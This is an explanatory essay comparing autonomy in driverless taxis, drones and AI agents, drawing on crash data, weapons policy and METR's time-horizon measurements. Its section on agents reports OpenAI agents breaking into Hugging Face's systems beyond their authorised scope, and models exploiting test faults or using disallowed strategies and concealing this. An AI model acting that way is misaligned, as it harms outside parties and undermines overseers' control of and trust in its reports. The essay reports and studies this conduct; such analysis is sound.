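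The comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are included. An ordinary benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. China has chosen a stricter benchmark for a mandatory standard that takes effect in July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that level 3 and level 4 systems will have to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Waymo's cars would probably meet this benchmark on injury crashes in the places it analysed, since they would fall short only if attentive drivers had less than 18% of the average crash rate.

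The safety analysis covers five metropolitan areas: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The record is good evidence of how safely the cars would drive on another dry evening in Phoenix, but much weaker evidence for January in Denver, because none of the five areas has Denver's long, snowy winters.

Some harms don't appear in crash statistics. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* recounts a report that a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Federal rules require companies to report collisions in which the driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The rules don't cover a car that delays an ambulance without hitting anything, even if a patient dies as a result.

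### What remote staff decide

When a driverless car meets a situation it can't handle, it can request help from a person elsewhere. J3016 calls this help *remote assistance* and limits it to information or advice. For example, if a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over, the assistant can look through the car's cameras, recognise an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The assistant can also draw a path around roadworks. The car's own system still does all the steering and braking.

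Waymo describes its remote staff in much the same way. They respond to the car's requests for information and may suggest a path, which the software can reject. In *remote driving*, by contrast, a person steers or brakes in real time and can overrule the system. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, and a car that sometimes needed a remote person to perform the fallback would be at level 3.

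A car may ask the assistant for help because it can't handle the situation itself, as with the empty bag, or because the company requires confirmation before it proceeds. An AI agent may contact its user for the same two reasons.

Either way, the car's safety and usefulness depend partly on the remote assistant. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on remote assistants' training, qualification, assessment, screen design and well-being at work (AVSC, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, but after the crash in Tempe it is sensible to examine the person involved as carefully as the machine.

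### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped in the street, including at junctions, and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited.

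The arithmetic of such a backlog is unforgiving. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs an answer once every 300 minutes, and each answer takes one minute. That makes about 3.3 requests a minute, so ten assistants are busy only a third of the time. Now suppose the lights fail and each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. The ten assistants can still give only ten answers a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one every

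1,000 / 10 = 100 minutes.

Each car drives for 10 minutes out of every 100 and stands still for the other 90. At any moment, about 900 of the cars are blocking the road, although none has a fault. The usual calculation of how many robots one person can supervise assumes that they need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once.

This was mostly a case of under-reliance, since the cars had crossed thousands of junctions without help. Waymo responded by giving its software information about power cuts so that the cars would proceed more decisively. This seems reasonable, though it would have been riskier without the evidence of those 7,000 crossings. The episode also shows a gap in the idea of an operating domain, which engineers usually describe as a list of conditions for a single car. A dark traffic light was inside the domain, but such a list doesn't capture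 what happens when hundreds of cars are at dark traffic lights.

### Three things a drone can do without a pilot

"Autonomous drone" is even vaguer than "autonomous car", because it may refer to any of three functions.

For a drone, *flying a route* means correcting for wind while following a series of map points that people chose. The drone can find its position by satellite or, if someone jams the signal, by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground.

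*Following a target* means keeping an object in view and steering towards it. A pilot marks a vehicle on her screen, and the software tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame. The pilot chooses the target, but the drone can then reach it without further input from her.

*Selecting and attacking a target* means that the software chooses which object to strike. People may have specified a type of target, such as a tank or a working radar, and an area to search, but not the individual tank or radar.

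The US Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons mainly by whether the weapon selects its own targets. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it flies to them by itself.

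This definition is narrower than many people assume, because flying skilfully does not make a weapon autonomous. It is also broader than a definition based on loss of control. In terms of self-directedness, the definition depends on who makes one particular decision, so a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can overrule it or switch it off. The directive does not cover mines, although a mine could also be said to "select" whoever steps on it. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review some proposed weapons.

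### What military drones have done

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 is a well-documented example of drones flying a route without a pilot. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, hid small drones in trucks and launched them near the bases. It said afterwards that it had combined manual control with artificial intelligence. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal but continued along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when they reached their assigned targets. On this account, people had chosen the targets, so the drones would count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. The SBU did not reveal how many drones finished the attack this way, and a country at war has reasons to exaggerate or conceal its technology.

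By then, software that follows a target had become practical. A small attack drone often loses contact with its pilot in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because it drops below the line of sight. Software that tracks a marked target can finish the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that the software raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from between five and ten. Outsiders can't easily check such wartime figures, but they explain why armies want the software. Bondar found that people were still choosing what to attack.

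Drones can select and attack targets themselves, and for some kinds of target the technology is old. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the last century, circles over an area and dives at radars when it detects their signals. Its crew choose the area and the kind of target, and the drone picks the individual radar. The software has little to interpret because it can find a radar by its transmissions. Soldiers and civilian vehicles are much harder to identify.

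It remains uncertain how often drones have selected people or vehicles by themselves in combat. In 2021, a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in this way. Wreckage seldom shows whether a drone chose its own target, because the same aircraft may have software for tracking a marked target and for finding its own, and only the people who launched it know which was on. Manufacturers' claims about what their products might do and ministries' policies of keeping people involved also do not show what happened on a particular flight.

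### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

Civilian drones mostly fly planned routes. Zipline, an American company, has delivered blood and medicines to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016. In its original system, workers load the package, fit a battery and launch a small fixed-wing aircraft from a catapult. The drone flies its route, drops the package by parachute near the hospital and returns to the launch site, where a wire catches it. Workers then prepare it for the next flight.

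The drone needs a different fallback from the taxi's because a fixed-wing aircraft can't pull over. If something serious fails, it comes down under its own parachute. This works well over farmland but might cause a crash over a motorway, so the route has to be part of the safety design.

### Scores for four machines

These scores are rough, and they describe each machine inside its own domain.

| Machine | Upkeep | Competence | Self-directedness | Range of tasks |
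|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Low: staff clean, repair and maintain it | High in mapped areas, with occasional remote advice | Medium: no driver steers it, but the company sets its area and can stop it | One |
| Delivery drone | Low: workers load it, launch it and change its battery | High on planned routes | Low: people choose the route and the package | One |
| Attack drone that tracks a marked target | None: it flies once | Medium: it can lose the target or confuse it with something similar | Low: a person chooses the target, though she may be unable to call the drone back | One |
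| Harpy | None if it attacks | High against radars that are transmitting, low against anything else | Medium: people choose the area and type of target, and it picks the radar | One |

None of these machines scores well on upkeep, but this matters little to their owners, who have staff to do it. The scores for self-directedness are less intuitive. The attack drone has more advanced software for interpreting images than the Harpy needs, yet the Harpy makes the more serious choice. The taxi and the Harpy both get "medium" for largely different reasons. A company can halt its taxis, while the Harpy's freedom lies in choosing its target. A single rating for self-directedness therefore omits about as much information as a single level of autonomy.

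### Why a narrow domain makes testing possible

In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis compares an airport-style shuttle with a driverless car. He describes a machine's surroundings as a set of states. The machine can trigger some changes of state, but others are outside its control. A plan is safe if none of these can lead to a bad state. When there are few enough states, a computer can check them all in advance.

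Suppose a shuttle can be at any of 100 positions on its track, at any of five speeds, with its doors open or closed. That gives 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 states, which a laptop can check in an instant. At a road junction, ten people and vehicles, each in any of 100 places, give 100^10 = 10^20 arrangements, even ignoring their speeds. Sifakis points out that the number of road users also changes unpredictably, and that traffic rules are harder to write down precisely than the rules of chess. In such surroundings, a machine has to plan as it goes and look only a limited way ahead.

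Nobody can check every state of a city street, but engineers can sample them, and a fixed domain makes the sample informative. Let f(c) be the share of driving that takes place in conditions c, and q(c) the crash rate in those conditions. The overall rate is the sum of f(c) · q(c) over all conditions. Suppose a car has 1 crash per million miles on dry roads and 20 on snow. In a city without snow, its rate is 1. In a city where 5% of its driving is on snow, the rate is

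0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95.

The rate has nearly doubled without any change to the software. More testing in the warm city would not have revealed the problem, because it gives no information about q(snow). The company can test on snow before it opens in the cold city, or exclude snow from the domain by stopping the service when snow is forecast, but only if someone has thought of snow beforehand.

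China's standard requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulations, on closed tracks and on public roads, and includes a review of their argument that the system is safe. Simulation can reproduce rare dangers thousands of times, but only those that programmers put in. Tests on public roads also expose the system to unexpected situations, but the rarest occur too infrequently to measure.

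### At the edge of the domain

A limit on where a machine may work is useful only if something enforces it. Under J3016, level 3 and 4 systems should monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them. This is easy at the boundary of a mapped area, because the car can track its position, but hard with fog or fading road markings. In one of the standard's examples, a level 3 car needs visible lane lines. If they disappear briefly, the car continues by using its map and following the vehicle ahead. If they disappear for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. The software therefore has to determine when the lines have been missing for too long.

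The fallback then has to work in conditions the car was not designed for. J3016 allows a system to be outside its domain for a while as it brings the car to a stop. This usually works because stopping is a much simpler task than driving, although the stopped car can block an ambulance.

Directive 3000.09 sets similar limits for weapons without using the car engineers' terms. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commanders intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further instructions from an operator. The directive also requires testing against adversaries who adapt, a problem that driverless taxis don't face from hazards such as snow. An enemy who learns how a drone's software identifies targets will put up decoys, paint his vehicles differently or park them beside a school bus. He chooses the conditions c and will favour those in which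 the drone fails most often, so last month's success rate may be a poor predictor of next month's. He will probably jam the radio as well. A drone that can't reach its operator then has only one acceptable fallback, which is to break off the attack, and an army that bought it to operate despite jamming will be reluctant to make it do that.

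## AI agents that take on many kinds of task

An AI agent's operating domain is less clear than a driverless taxi's, because a user can ask it to do almost anything, such as repair a faulty program or compare insurance policies.

### How an agent works

Molina describes an AI agent as having three main parts: a large language model, a memory and a set of tools. By itself, the model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call a *harness* or *scaffold*, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. In Molina's example, a user asks whether to take an umbrella to Madrid tomorrow. The model writes that it will consult a weather service, receives the forecast and answers that the sky will be clear.

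Longer jobs repeat this cycle many times. When an agent repairs a program, it goes roughly like this:

1. The harness gives the model the user's request, a description of each tool and any notes saved from earlier work.
2. The model writes a plan and asks to use a tool, for example to run the program's tests.
3. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the tests and adds the results to the text.
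4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next step, such as a change to one line of code.
5. The model asks for the tests again. If one still fails, it goes back to step 4. If they all pass, it reports to the user.

Little in this loop is specific to programming. The request and the plan are in ordinary language, and the model learned from text on many subjects, so it can also plan other kinds of task. The tools can be general too. Some agents take images of a computer screen as input and operate the mouse and keyboard, so they can try to use almost any program that a person can.

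The loop is weakest at the last step, because many tasks, such as planning a holiday, have no such test.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, on work in consulting, finance, design and law. One benchmark included the task of working out from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. The model answered 62.5% of that benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts.

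That figure is compatible with quite different levels of reliability. If the model had the same chance *p* of answering every question, then

*p*^5 = 0.625, so *p* ≈ 91%.

If the model always answered some questions correctly and always failed the others, its average would be 62.5%. The true average must lie between the two figures. A model that failed this consistently might be easier to use, despite its lower average, because a user could learn which questions it gets wrong and check only those.

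A better test of general autonomy is how an agent handles tasks that are new to it. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently they learn what to do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% and needed about half as many actions per level as people did. It used a special harness that rival developers can't use, and its score with the standard harness was 62.7%. The model was the same both times, so an agent's competence depends on both the model and the harness. The test's organisers also point out that its puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the world.

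### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as logistic regression on the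 logarithm of the task's duration, which one can write as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

*t*₈₀ = *h* / 4^(1/*b*).

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *b* is 1, and the same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 1.8 hours and a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The ten-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it illustrates the risk of leaving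 this agent alone with two days of important work.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with that last group.

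| Model | METR added it to its chart in | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Nearly 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | About 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so small differences between rows mean little. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the values for 14 models with the new tasks, and most stayed within the old margins of error. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered this to 12 in March after finding a mistake in its calculations.

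METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at 16-hour tasks, and there are no longer ones. Its 50% horizon then depends entirely on how the curve continues:

| Steepness *b* | 50% horizon |
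|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 hours |
| 1 | 64 hours |
| 0.8 | 91 hours |

Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests or used strategies that the tasks ruled out, and its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

On 20 November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months, or just over a threefold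 increase each year.

Agents did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers can easily reward a model during training when a computer can check its answer. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because months may pass before anyone can tell that it was good.

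### Why agents do worse in ordinary work

Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their own employees' tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's November figures by the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

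This is fast progress, but the rates are far below what METR's horizons suggest. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and *b* is again 1, it should succeed at a three-hour task with probability

40 / (40 + 3) ≈ 93%.

Part of the gap comes from how human task times are measured. METR's specialists are new to each project, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes OpenAI's staff three hours might then take one of METR's specialists 30 hours. That lowers the prediction to 40/70 ≈ 57%, and the prediction for a six-hour task would be 40%. Both are fairly close to OpenAI's figures, although they assume the largest speed difference in those estimates.

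The tenfold correction works less well at 80% reliability. The agent with the 40-hour horizon should manage ten hours at 80%, or one hour after the correction, but the estimates for OpenAI and Google are much shorter. If one treats OpenAI's two groups as tasks of exactly three and six hours, the formula gives a *b* of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. Naam, who makes some allowance for badly posed tasks and faulty tools, estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Agents in real jobs therefore seem to fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing background or an unclear request.

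Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are misleading about what agents can do now and how fast they will improve. His case about the present is strong, and METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. His claim about the rate of improvement is harder to assess because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate that improvement.

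Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These results come from a single research department, whose staff also reported that most of the main ideas behind the latest models still came from people.

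OpenAI measured its own agents, so outside checks would be valuable. The closest thing to an outside check at a rival company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR (2026) had ten working days and five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

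Even if the research did speed up this much, the speedup is weak evidence of how autonomous the agents were, since a tool such as a better microscope can speed up research without doing any by itself. Judging the agents' autonomy would require knowing which work they completed without help.

### How much freedom users give agents

Agents do not always have the chance to use all their abilities. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines both how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and about a million actions by agents that customers built on its models. Here too, a company measured its own products, and it used Claude to do much of the classifying.

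Anthropic measured *turns*, the periods an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half ended within about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% all lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025, and by January 2026 this minimum had passed 45 minutes. It rose steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious projects also contributed.

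By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step, which moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure whether people stepped in when it mattered.

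The agent also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Its reasons help to separate a lack of competence from a lack of permission:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
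| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last row is purely about permission. When the agent needs test results or a clearer request, it can't do the job properly without help, and more freedom would make things worse. The top row could reflect a need for help or for permission, since an agent may offer a choice because it can't tell which approach is better or because the decision belongs to the user.

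Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One of its arguments compares the nearly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with the roughly 42 minutes of the longest turns. Anthropic admits that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the comparison is weak for two reasons. The five hours are how long the tasks would take a person, and an agent might do the same work in one hour. The agent also fails at tasks of that length half the time, so most people would want to check on it before it finished one.

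Its figures from inside the company are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled, while the interventions they had to make fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these employees work for the company that built the agent, so they probably know its weaknesses unusually well.

Of the actions taken by customer-built agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, looked irreversible. Complex tasks have more steps than people can approve, and human involvement was less common in them, at 67% of actions compared with 87% for the simplest tasks.

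Supervision gets even harder when one person runs many agents. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each using an average of 5.7 "agent workdays" a day. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous work, so the average researcher had about 46 hours of agent activity to supervise each day. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen.

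### Agents that exceeded their permissions

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. METR and OpenAI published reports on the incident in August. OpenAI later abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

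These agents clearly had freedom from steering. They also had more freedom from restriction than anyone meant to give them, because they could ignore the limits placed on them. It is less clear whether they had goals of their own. METR found that the agents in the July attack seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. This intermediate goal makes sense as a step towards the goal that people had given them, which was to do well in the test.

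A badly specified task is therefore part of the explanation. People taking an exam know without being told that they may not enter the examiner's office. An instruction to get the best possible result doesn't include that rule, so an agent that finds the office unlocked may go in.

But agents sometimes break rules that their instructions do contain. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that a task explicitly disallows, which are hard to blame on a gap in the wording. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond what the user intended, and separately by how much it did to conceal this. "Knowingly" can mean that the limit appeared in the agent's instructions or, less conclusively, in the reasoning it wrote before acting, so the word need not imply consciousness.

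A third explanation is training. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and if some rewarded attempts broke a rule unnoticed, the model may have learned to treat rules as obstacles. One could distinguish this from bad wording by stating the missing rule clearly and running the task again. If the behaviour stops, the wording was at fault, but if it only becomes rarer, training probably contributed. METR believes that the wording of a test's instructions can affect how often models cheat, so wording probably explains some cases.

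*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level a machine achieves set objectives, at the middle level it adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the top level it develops its own objectives. The July attack fits the middle level better than the top one. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can do great harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it. Adewumi and colleagues argue that weapons at the middle level would be an existential threat if nobody responsible oversaw them.

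The explanation matters mainly because it determines the remedy. Developers can fix a missing rule by writing it down, but they have to retrain a model that has learned to get around rules. Until then, the harness has to enforce the limits, since it can refuse an action whatever the model writes.

### Robots run by general-purpose models

Engineers have begun to use the same kind of model to control robots. Molina describes two designs. In one, a language model makes the plan and calls on separate software for seeing and moving. In the other, a single *vision-language-action model*, trained as a whole, handles perception, planning and the generation of actions. The combined model is more flexible, but it usually needs more computing power, and what it has learned is harder to interpret.

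Molina's example of a conventional robot is a drone that inspects aircraft in a hangar. It has a neural network for spotting defects, a three-dimensional map for planning its route, and a simple reaction that stops it before it hits something. Engineers can test each part separately, but the drone can only inspect aircraft. A robot with a general-purpose model could at least attempt a request such as "clear the table" in a kitchen nobody had prepared for it.

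Success with software is a poor guide to how well such a robot would do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to other fields, including self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but time horizons of very different lengths. Much of the data was less robust than the data for software. Robots also benefit less from retrying. A software agent can restore a file after a failed repair, but a robot that drops a glass then faces a different task.

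Claims about unfamiliar tasks need particular care in robotics. If a robot has practised picking up cups, people may describe a new cup, a new kitchen and a new job such as folding a towel all as unfamiliar. Only success at the new job is evidence that the robot can do a wider range of tasks. Success in a new kitchen shows that it can do an old task in more conditions, which is also valuable but is closer to what a driverless taxi needs in a new city.

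### A taxi, a drone and an AI agent compared

| | Driverless taxi | Inspection drone | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | One task, on streets the company has chosen | One task, at bridges an engineer has chosen | Many kinds of computer task, including ones nobody listed |
| Reliability | High: about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's figures | High at holding its course in calm weather, lower at judging cracks | Uneven: from 25% to 79% across kinds of research work at OpenAI |
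| Permissions | The company sets them for the whole fleet | Engineers set them for each inspection | Vary from approval of every action to none at all |
| Upkeep | Staff charge, clean and repair it | A crew changes its batteries and rotors | Data-centre staff do nearly all of it, and somebody pays for the computing |
| Predictability | Good for the result of a trip, lower for each manoeuvre | Good on a planned route | Poor on new tasks, and the same request can lead to different steps |

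The gap between the AI agent and the two specialised machines has narrowed most in competence at tasks whose results a computer can check. In about a year and a half, the 50% horizon rose from under two hours to about a working week. Users also let agents run for longer and approve fewer of their actions by hand, so the gap in permissions has begun to narrow too.

The gap in reliability remains wide, especially in work that needs judgement. Upkeep has hardly changed, except that it costs more. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the rates customers pay, up from $1,500 in September. Agents may even have become less predictable, because they now attempt longer jobs with more steps that nobody watches. Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, which leaves owners with less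 evidence about what an agent will do next.
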